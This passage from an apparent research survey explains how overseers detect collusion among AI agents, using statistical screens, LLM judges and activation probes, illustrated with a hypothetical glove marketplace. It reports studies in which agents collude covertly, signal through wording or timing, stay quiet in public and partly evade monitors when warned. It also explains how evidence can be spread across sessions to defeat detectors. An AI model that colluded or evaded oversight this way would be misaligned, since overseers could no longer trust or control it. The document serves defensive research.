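AI developers also have to find groups of customer accounts that act together. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. One busy customer could reach that number, so the size of the campaign became clear only when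 Anthropic considered the accounts together.

In a later joint advisory on these campaigns, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused the same companies and three others. The advisory describes several practices that could help an investigator link accounts. The companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, so payment records might connect the accounts. They also switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. If traffic falls on one set of accounts after a block and immediately rises on another, the same customer may be behind both.

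The companies also hid links by sending requests through resellers that removed information about the user, and through proxies that disguised where the requests came from. According to the advisory, they spread their work across several providers so that none could detect all of it. Each provider, like Lek, then had a record of only some of the activity. Providers can partly overcome this by exchanging evidence. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

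### Recognizing bidders by their habits

Colluding agents have to recognize each other too, and an anonymous market makes this harder. Nazzini and Henderson's *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (2024) describes a possible workaround in the electricity market of Alberta, Canada. In 2013, the province's market surveillance administrator raised concerns that suppliers were "tagging" their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognize them and coordinate prices. For example, a supplier could end all of its prices in 7 cents.

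A machine-learning classifier identified the supplier behind a bid with an average accuracy of 86%. After the administrator's report, suppliers seemed to randomize their bids, and the obvious patterns in the decimals disappeared. The classifier's accuracy fell, then recovered to 82% within three months.

The suppliers may have found subtler tags, or the classifier may have learned to recognize innocent habits, such as how each supplier usually prices its power plants. Either way, the bids weren't really anonymous, and rivals with a similar classifier could have identified who made them. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the suppliers coordinated their prices.

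An overseer could use the same technique to link an agent to its earlier activity after an operator restarts it under a new identifier. The technique would work best on agents with distinctive instructions or tasks. Copies of one model that do the same job may be too similar to tell apart.

### The number of pairs

With 1,200 agents, the marketplace has 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs to compare. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will flag about 7,200 innocent pairs. If ten agents are colluding, there are only 45 guilty pairs, so even if the test finds them all, only about one flagged pair in 160 will be guilty.

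The false alarms would also give each agent about 12 false links in the graph, enough to join nearly all 1,200 agents into one connected group. The table compares some remedies, assuming that false alarms occur independently.

| Remedy | Expected false alarms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,194 pairs | Far too many to investigate |
| Compare only the most active 10% of agents | 71 pairs | Misses less active colluders |
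| Require a link on each of two days | 72 pairs | Misses groups that act once |
| Require four agents that are all linked to each other | 0.09 groups | Misses pairs, trios and looser groups |
| Cut the false-alarm rate per pair to 0.00000007 | 0.05 pairs | Misses all but the strongest links |

The last remedy also takes a lot of computation. An overseer would need more than 14 million random reassignments for each comparison to estimate such a small probability. Silva and colleagues used 100,000, which is too few to establish that a match is rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

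Real false alarms aren't independent. If agent A behaves like B because both are copies of one model, and B behaves like C for the same reason, A will probably behave like C too. Innocent agents can therefore form dense groups far more often than the table shows, so requiring four linked agents may work less well than it appears to there.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using hashtags, in each of 26 information operations, and found unusually dense groups of accounts throughout the data. Under one definition of chance, their theory predicted that detection would be impossible for 51 of the combinations of operation and action. A search still found an unusually dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of these groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection probably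 would. A dense group is a reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of coordination by itself.

How easy coordination is to detect depends heavily on how chance is defined. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions, and the share of cases in which they expected detection to be easy ranged from 36% to 84%. A strict definition treats more shared timing as innocent, such as two accounts reacting to the same popular post. This reduces false alarms but can hide real coordination. If the glove marketplace treats every price rise after a supplier's notice as innocent, it will miss agents that use those notices as a signal to raise prices together.

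### Scan statistics

When each agent has its own suspicion score, the overseer can look for a group without comparing pairs of agents. A *scan statistic* finds the group whose combined score is least likely to occur by chance. Martin Kulldorff developed the method in 1997 to find unusual clusters on maps, and in 2012 Daniel Neill made it fast enough to search large numbers of possible groups.

Suppose six agents have suspicion scores of 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.0, measured in standard deviations above the average for innocent agents. To compare groups of different sizes, the overseer adds up the scores in each group and divides the total by the square root of the group's size, because totals vary more in larger groups.

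| Group | Total score | Total / √size |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.2 | 2.97 |
| A, B, C | 6.0 | 3.46 |
| A, B, C, D | 6.3 | 3.15 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 5.8 | 2.59 |
| All six | 4.8 | 1.96 |

The table leaves out groups such as A, C and D because the best group of any given size always consists of the highest-scoring agents, as Mohsin and Rahman explain for a similar scan of probe scores. For 1,200 agents, the overseer therefore needs to check only one group of each size.

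A, B and C are the main suspects. If the overseer had suspected these three in advance, the probability of a result this high by chance would be about 1 in 3,800, assuming that scores among innocent agents are independent and follow a bell curve. But the overseer chose the group with the highest result out of 57 possible groups, which makes a high result by chance more likely. Multiplying by 57 corrects for this and gives a probability of at most 1.5%.

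The correction matters more as the number of agents grows. Among the 287 million possible groups of three in a population of 1,200 innocent agents, about 76,000 would score at least 3.46 by chance. Multiplying by the number of possible groups is too crude at this size. A better method is to simulate many sets of innocent scores, run the same search on each, and count how often the best group scores at least as high as the best group in the real data.

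### How large and how similar a group must be

Picking the highest-scoring agents doesn't work when the evidence is in the links between agents. There are more than 10²⁴ possible groups of ten among 1,200 agents, so the overseer can't check them all. Iannucci and colleagues calculated how strong the links have to be for faster methods to succeed.

They begin with each pair's *p-value*, the probability that an innocent pair would act at least as closely together. They convert this into a link score, −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for innocent pairs. For a group of *k* among *n* agents, detection is unreliable if the group's average link score is below the smaller of

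√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*².

"Unreliable" means that the false-alarm rate and the share of real groups missed add up to at least 34%, whatever test the overseer uses. The formulas are approximations and assume one colluding group whose members are equally closely linked. The table applies these formulas, and the corresponding limits for fast methods, to the marketplace.

| | 10 colluders among 1,200 | 100 colluders among 1,200 |
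|---|---|---|
| Average link score below which every test is unreliable | 1.03 | 0.17 |
| Average link score above which a fast test can detect the group | 3.85 | 0.17 |

A group of 100 colluders is much easier to detect than a group of ten because it contains 4,950 pairs, so many weak similarities add up. An average score of 0.17 corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.31, compared with 0.37 for innocent pairs. For ten colluders, a fast test needs a typical p-value of about 0.008. These limits are optimistic for an overseer who wants to identify a group's members, because that is harder than detecting that the group exists.

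Combining four independent, equally informative traces halves the required score. The benefit was smaller in the 26 operations because members of the same operation often used different kinds of action. Combining traces made detection easy only in operations where at least one trace already did so alone. Luceri and colleagues gained more from combining traces, so an overseer should probably examine both the separate and the combined scores.

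Identifying the members was difficult even with the best single trace, reposts of the same post. Iannucci and colleagues found a median F1 of 0.62, even though they gave the method the number of the operation's accounts to look for. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

### Agents that adapt to the detector

Once agents know which traces an overseer uses, they can change their behavior to avoid leaving them. Ghanem (2026) designed a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The overseer can see some of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but not the inside of their models or their private instructions. In one proposed test, agents from competing suppliers bid for contracts and secretly agree on who will win each round. With eight bidders, they only need to communicate which of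 the eight will win, which they could do through the wording or timing of a bid.

The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages help to predict the winner over many rounds
- whether the results depend on which agent is which, tested by shuffling their identities
- unusual choices of words
- patterns in the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in the tools the agents use and the information they give them.

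To avoid detection, colluders would have to hide all of these at once. Ghanem sets the alarm threshold using episodes known to be innocent. This works only if later innocent episodes resemble those, and a new model or task could change how innocent agents behave.

In the proposed experiments, an adversary repeatedly changes its code to lower the detector's score while still getting its message across. Ghanem has not yet reported measurements, and the result tables in the August 2026 paper contain placeholders, so it is unknown how well the detector works.

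The paper does prove a limit that applies to any detector with the same access. Let ε measure how much the colluders' visible behavior differs from innocent behavior, with zero meaning that they are identical. Then

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of cases. If the overseer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message adds to the evidence separately, the limit falls to 3.5%.

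However, evidence can build up over time. If the colluders make 100 independent decisions with the same small difference in each, the total ε is 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. Colluders can counter this by spreading their messages over many sessions, because a detector that starts afresh each session never accumulates enough evidence. Ghanem suggests connecting the sessions with stable agent identifiers, which would require the marketplace to record which earlier copy each agent continues.

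## Reading agents' messages and internal activations

Prices and timing can show that the glove agents act alike, but they rarely show why. To find out, an overseer can read what the agents wrote or examine the activations the models produced while writing it. Messages are easier to obtain and interpret. Activations are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, but they may reflect something an agent left out of its messages.

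### Language models as judges

Agents write too much for people to read, so overseers often give the transcripts to another language model, called a *judge*. They can ask the judge a narrow question. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of agents that check each other's work, the judge decided only whether a conversation contained a two-sided agreement to accept that work. The other results came directly from the agents' recorded verdicts. Mohsin and Rahman asked their judges about one agent at a time and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as that agent's suspicion score. They told the judges to disregard weak signs, such as similar phrasing or agreement with the majority.

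Rose and colleagues tested judges on simulated games of blackjack with four players. In half the games, one player counted cards and signaled to a partner when to bet more, using a code of ordinary table talk the two had invented beforehand. The table shows how two models did as judges. Qwen3-32B is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, and Claude Sonnet 5 is a more powerful commercial model.

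| Judge | What it received besides the transcript | Collusive games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | A general request to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the card-counting scheme | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of collusion in committees | 1 | 0 |
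| Claude Sonnet 5 | A general request to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the card-counting scheme | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Carissa Cullen, one of the researchers, says that Claude Sonnet 5 "did not produce useful results" as a judge. This was true when the model was given a general request, but it made no mistakes once it had a description and examples of the scheme. However, an overseer seldom knows the scheme in advance.

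### What the messages leave out

Messages can carry content that even a careful reader can't detect. Agents may also write nothing incriminating where the overseer can see it. In Mohsin and Rahman's simulated committees, the agents discuss two options for four rounds and then vote, and some of them secretly collude to get the worse option chosen. In 57% of the 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote.

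To estimate how much the public discussion could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman used a language model to label which option each message supported. On a sample of 60 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three people 97% of the time. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 5% of collusion attempts overall and none of those in which the colluders had kept their preference quiet. On a second task, in which agents reviewed software changes, it detected 36% of attempts.

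Mohsin and Rahman treat this classifier as an upper bound on what any reader of the public messages could find, but their results suggest that the bound is too low. At the same false-alarm rate, a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20% of the committee attempts, and the better of their two judges caught 25%. Tone and phrasing evidently contain some information that the agents' stated positions don't. Still, three-quarters of the attempts went undetected by every text-based monitor they tried.

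Most of the quiet attempts failed, and only 19% of the successful attempts were quiet. An overseer would still want to know about quiet attempts that fail, because the same agents could succeed next time.

### Adding up evidence over many conversations

A single conversation may contain too little evidence to justify an alarm. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Om Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) therefore combines several text-based tests over repeated runs of the same group of agents. The result is a *sequential test*, which updates the evidence after each run and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm by chance.

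Rose and colleagues explain the standard way to avoid this problem. Suppose the glove marketplace has a text-based test that gives a positive result on 60% of days for a colluding pair of agents and 20% of days for an innocent pair. The marketplace keeps an evidence score for each pair, starting at 1. A positive day is three times as likely under collusion, so it triples the score. A negative day is half as likely (40% against 80%), so it halves the score. The marketplace raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. At most 1% of innocent pairs will ever reach that score, however long the marketplace watches them, while a colluding pair will take about two weeks on average.

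The guarantee depends on knowing how innocent agents behave. If innocent pairs actually give a positive result on 40% of days, the evidence against them tends to grow slowly, and almost all of them will eventually cause an alarm. The method also requires the group to stay the same from run to run, so it too depends on stable agent identifiers.

### How a probe works

A probe can detect a pattern in an agent's activations even if its messages look innocent. Rose and colleagues train one in four steps:

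1. They run conversations in which some agents have secret instructions to collude, and record each agent's activations at the end of its messages. In Qwen3-32B, each layer of the model produces 5,120 numbers at that point.
2. They label each list of numbers "colluder" or "honest".
3. They use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each number. The weights make the weighted total as high as possible for colluders and as low as possible for honest agents.
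4. They apply the same weights to a new agent's activations, and the total is its suspicion score.

The weights can reflect any difference between the two sets of examples, including differences that have nothing to do with a decision to collude.

An overseer then has to combine the agents' scores into one score for the group. The simplest rule uses the highest score. Another rule, which Rose and colleagues call Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. The table applies both rules to two invented committees.

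| | Agents' scores | Highest score | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members collude | 2.4, 1.8, 0.2, −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| All are honest, but the case involves fraud | 2.5, 2.3, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The topic has raised every agent's score in the honest committee, so the group with the highest score is the wrong one. Deception Split identifies the correct group, but it assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude.

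Rose and colleagues also tried three other rules. One measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the probe. The other two each use an additional classifier, one trained on the agents' activations and the other on statistics such as the average and spread of the agents' scores.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes still work on tasks unlike those used to train them. The training tasks are 50 committee decisions in fields such as medicine, finance and hiring. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients gets a liver transplant. Two of its four members have secret instructions to favor the weaker candidate because a major donor wants that patient chosen, and they plan their arguments in a private channel. Each case also has a version without colluders.

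The researchers varied the names, wording and motives in the prompts, and made some honest agents as forceful as the colluders, so that the probes wouldn't just learn the prompts' style. All four members also received the same final request for a recommendation. But the colluders' standing instructions still contained the secret order, which could affect their activations.

The table gives the AUROC of the best of the five rules for each model. The other-tasks column covers six kinds of work, including sabotaged code review, stock promotion and slanted news reporting.

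| Model | Committees | Other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (three tasks only) | 0.99 |

The probes' blackjack results are impressive because most of the judges did badly on the same games. The correlation between the partner's bets and the count averaged only 0.42, so the probes detected many card-counting attempts that didn't work well.

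But no single rule was best in every case, and an overseer has to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS-20B's blackjack games, the rule that compares activations scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, Qwen3-32B's best result on the tasks other than blackjack fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although its blackjack results stayed near perfect.

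At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best rule for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion on the other tasks. That figure is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, this part of the benchmark has at most 36 innocent runs, so even one false alarm would exceed 1% and the rate can't be measured accurately.

The probes did worse at detecting collusion that the agents hadn't been told to commit. Rose and colleagues recreated an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang in which two agents have to check each other's work but can't exchange enough information to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway. The best of the five rules reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

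When explaining or reflecting on their verdicts, the agents mentioned collusion in only two of those 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe also did no better than guessing on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. A classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents had made their deals openly in their shared channel. The two teams used different episodes, but together the results suggest that an overseer should read what agents write to each other and not rely on the explanations they give afterward.

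### AcMAS

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, take a different approach. Their detector, AcMAS, averages the activations of agents doing normal work. It then calculates each agent's distance from the average as

distance = 1 − similarity to the normal average.

Similarity is highest when the agent's activations show the same pattern as the average. AcMAS flags any agent whose distance from the average exceeds 0.12, a threshold the researchers chose using examples of both normal and compromised agents. About 50 examples of normal work are enough to calculate a reliable average.

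Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents whose prompts, tools or memories an attacker had tampered with. AcMAS's F1 score (precision and recall combined) averaged 0.94 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace. The best competing method, which analyzes the pattern of messages between agents, averaged 0.71 and 0.43 in those two settings. AcMAS's false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 7%, which would be too high for a marketplace with 1,200 agents.

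AcMAS can also push a flagged agent's activations back toward the normal average so the agent can keep working. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 88% to 3%, and the agents still completed 98% of their tasks. When the best competing method removed suspicious agents instead, the remaining agents completed 83% of theirs.

These agents had been attacked and hadn't chosen to work together. AcMAS checks each agent separately, so several alarms at once could mean that the agents are colluding or that one attacker has deceived them all. Xu and colleagues add that the detector needs new examples of normal operation when the agents' work changes, and that an attacker might evade it by shifting the activations gradually.

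### When the outcome gives the answer away

Monitors look better than they are in some tests because they can already see the result of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful when every colluder votes for the worse option, which honest agents rarely do. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for that option therefore has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it catches nothing before the vote. The two judges' AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

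Mohsin and Rahman score every attempt before the vote, whether or not it later succeeds. For NARCBench's committees, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 attempts in which both colluders coordinated and voted as instructed, so the perfect scores on those committees provide little evidence about attempts that fail.

### Agents that refused to collude

In both the NARCBench and AcMAS tests, the agents counted as guilty had received harmful instructions or information, and the innocent agents hadn't. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing what an agent had received, regardless of what the agent did with it.

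Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction to collude, followed by a note saying they had decided not to take part. These agents refused as intended in 681 of 706 private replies. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The code for AcMAS isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version of its detector. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that refused, compared with 19% of agents in ordinary committees. It also flagged 76% of agents that had a private channel and used it honestly.

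These results are a smaller problem for AcMAS than for a collusion probe. An operator worried about tampering would want to know that an agent had received a malicious instruction, even if the agent resisted it. But an overseer using a probe to look for colluders would accuse nearly every agent that refused.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe whose innocent examples included agents that refused and agents that coordinated honestly. This *hard-negative probe* separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 86% of attempts before the vote. When they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the probe had apparently been relying mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing.

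Another comparison supports this conclusion. Some agents were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. The probe flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% of the cases in which the colluders acted. Its alarms depended partly on what the agents did, but the instruction alone was often enough to trigger one.

The deletion test gives the probe activations unlike any in its training data, which alone could lower its accuracy. The same deletion also lowered the AUROC less in other tests, to 0.75 on the software task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. The instruction seems to account for most, but not all, of the probe's success.

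### Free choices and implanted goals

To look for signs of the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them that taking part was their own choice. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The choice probe from the earlier comparison of detectors was trained to separate these two groups. It couldn't rely on the instruction, since all the agents had received the same one. When the researchers deleted the instruction, the probe could still distinguish colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision.

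This information isn't yet good enough for a reliable monitor, since the best version of the choice probe misses more than half of all attempts. The probe's worst false alarms come from agents that coordinate honestly, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement rather than bad intent. More data may not solve the problem, because in one version, training on 674 joiners instead of 160 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

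The researchers also tested for collusion without instructing the agents to collude. They *fine-tuned* (further trained) one copy of a model on replies from agents that had colluded, after removing the instruction to collude from the examples. They fine-tuned another copy on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. Every agent then received the same honest prompt on ten new cases. In a pilot, agents trained on the collusive replies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, and those trained on the honest replies never did.

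The hard-negative probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option. A probe trained on instructed agents can therefore detect some goals that don't come from an instruction. But its alarm threshold no longer worked. It flagged every group with the implanted goal, along with 21% of the comparison groups and 28% of groups that used the original model. The choice probe had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the implanted goal. Fine-tuning may also have left traces of the colluders' writing style, which the hard-negative probe could detect instead of the goal.

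Mohsin and Rahman conclude that probes mainly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't refused. In another experiment, they edited colluders' activations during writing to erase the pattern that the probe detects. This reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern didn't reduce it. Adding the probe's pattern to agents that had refused didn't make them collude. The model seems to use the pattern when it colludes, but the pattern isn't enough to cause collusion.

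In the glove marketplace, an alarm from such a probe might mean that someone invited a wholesaler's agent to join a cartel and the agent declined. The marketplace would want to know about the invitation, but it shouldn't penalize the wholesaler.

### An alarm during the conversation

Rose and colleagues score a conversation only after it ends, and most of their rules work best when the number of colluding agents is roughly known. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that avoids both limitations. After each round, it scores every agent's latest message and raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. To identify the suspects, it uses a scan statistic, the method described earlier for finding the most suspicious group.

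At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the round when the colluders received their instruction. Before the vote, the scan also identified exactly the colluding agents. Both results are less impressive than they seem because the monitor used the hard-negative probe, so it was mostly finding the agents that had received the instruction. A lone colluder was the hardest to detect.

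Mohsin and Rahman first set the probe's threshold using honest conversations whose wording resembled the training examples. Instructions with new wording raised the scores of some innocent agents, causing more false alarms than intended. When they set the threshold using wording that wasn't in the training examples, the false-alarm rate was 1%, as intended, and recall was 86%.

Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. In a version of the monitor with a fixed threshold, recall fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned all the agents that it could examine their activations, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Nobody trained these agents to defeat the probe, and agents with that training could be a much harder test.

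### What to check before trusting a monitor

Mohsin and Rahman turn their findings into a list of tests for any collusion monitor, including one that reads only text. The table adapts the main tests to the glove marketplace.

| Check | How the marketplace could do it |
|---|---|
| Hide the outcome | Score simulated conversations before the agents set their prices, including attempts that fail |
| Include agents that refuse | Invite test agents to join a cartel and count how many of those that decline are flagged |
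| Include honest cooperation | Test agents that share delivery schedules with permission |
| Remove the instruction | Delete the invitation from the colluders' input and score their messages again |
| Try a much simpler monitor | Use only the length, number and order of messages |
| Try collusion without instructions | Tell agents only to earn a profit, and see whether the monitor detects any that collude |
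| Reset the threshold locally | Choose it using known innocent activity on the marketplace |
| Measure strict false-alarm rates | Collect thousands of innocent conversations |

The simpler monitor is worth trying because it can do surprisingly well. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a classifier that used only the number and length of messages, speaking order and group size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing, when the innocent agents had also received the instruction.

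A monitor that ranks suspects well in a new setting can still need a new alarm threshold there. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and software tasks without retraining it, its AUROC stayed above 0.96. But thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate produced rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other.

### Who can use a probe

A probe needs the activations of every agent it monitors. Developers can record them for their own models, and so can any operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Rose and colleagues say that developers often give outside evaluators access to activations before releasing a model. An operator that rents a model over the internet usually receives only its text.

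Probes require little extra computation for an operator who can read the models' activations. AcMAS's checks, for example, added about 0.2% to the models' computing time. But researchers have tested these detectors on open-weight models, so it isn't clear how well they would work on the most capable commercial ones.

The glove marketplace has no access to the wholesalers' models. It could ask the models' developer to run a probe and share the scores. These would reveal less about the wholesalers' business than full transcripts, but the marketplace would have to trust a company whose model was under suspicion. If the wholesalers used models from three developers, each model would need its own probe and threshold, and all three developers would have to cooperate. Without that cooperation, the marketplace would have to rely on the agents' messages and actions.

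## Deciding whether an alert shows collusion

A price screen, a link graph or a probe can show an overseer where to look. The overseer needs more evidence to conclude that the agents colluded, because most alerts are false and many real patterns have innocent causes.

### What one alert is worth

Suppose the glove marketplace monitors 10,000 episodes a day, 10 of them collusive, with a detector as accurate as the choice probe (45% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate). The detector would raise an average of 4.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, so only about 4% of the alerts would be real, as in the earlier example with that probe.

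A second test can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 2 of the 4.5 true alerts and only 1 of the 100 false ones. Two-thirds of the episodes that both tests flag are then collusive. Each independent alert multiplies the odds of collusion by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, in this case 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 22 after one alert, and reach about 2 to 1 after two. However, requiring both tests to flag an episode misses eight of the ten collusive episodes.

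Combining tests loses most of its benefit if they make the same mistakes. The choice probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, and a language-model judge might also mistake honest private coordination for collusion. If the judge confirmed 70% of the true alerts but also half of the false ones, its confirmation would multiply the odds that an alert is true by only 1.4.

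| Episodes flagged by | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Two independent tests | 2.0 | 1 | 67% |
| Two tests with overlapping mistakes | 3.2 | 50 | 6% |

The marketplace can measure how often both tests raise the same false alarm by running the first on 10,000 episodes known to be innocent, then running the second on the 100 or so that the first flags. An independent test would flag about one of them. A price screen and a probe are more likely to be independent than two probes trained on the same examples, but a single cause can still trigger both. For example, a glove shortage could raise prices and also lead the agents to write often about raising them.

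### Shared models, shared news and impossible rules

Copies of one model behave alike even when nothing rewards them for it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. For every model, two copies were substantially more likely to give the same answer than two people were. When the researchers rewarded pairs for giving different answers, copies of a model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. When they rewarded matching, copies matched 72% of the time without communicating, compared with 31% for people. Matching prices are therefore weak evidence that copies of a model are communicating secretly.

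Agents can also act alike because they received the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Like colluding sellers, these agents would fail a regret test, because each could have done better by acting differently. But they lost as a group, whereas colluding sellers gain by holding back.

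The same researchers found even closer synchronization in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Sixteen agents sent jobs to two servers, one that could finish six jobs per round and one that could finish two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server first. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. This happened in all 12 groups, although the agents exchanged no messages and each was instructed only to finish its own job. In a related experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and requests spread more evenly in two models. An overseer could try this on agents suspected of collusion, since agents that had agreed to move together would probably keep doing so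 despite the irrelevant numbers.

Sometimes the agents are cooperating as their operators intended, and their instructions and permissions will usually show it. Collusion is harder to judge when the agents have been given a rule they cannot follow. In *Sticky Collusion*, which builds on the checking experiment by Shi and colleagues mentioned earlier, an agent may approve its partner's code only after reading the complete log of the work. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages. They earn points for judging the work correctly, and approving it usually earns them points. Most agents reject everything at first and later start approving work from a summary. *Sticky Collusion* calls this "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". An overseer who finds agents approving each other's work without the required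 checks should confirm that the rule could be followed before accusing them.

### Problems that each agent leaves to the others

A team can look as though it has agreed to keep quiet about a danger when each member has left it to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

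With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

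In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did, which may explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but they explained the gap on the news task much less clearly.

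Peer review and group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. An overseer could use this remedy to help distinguish neglect from collusion. If a team fixes the fault once someone is in charge of it, the cause was probably neglect. This wouldn't prove neglect, since an honest safety lead could also stop collusion. The experiments used only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

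Agents that serve different people can also harm the group without colluding. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one user, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| What the users shared | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
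|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

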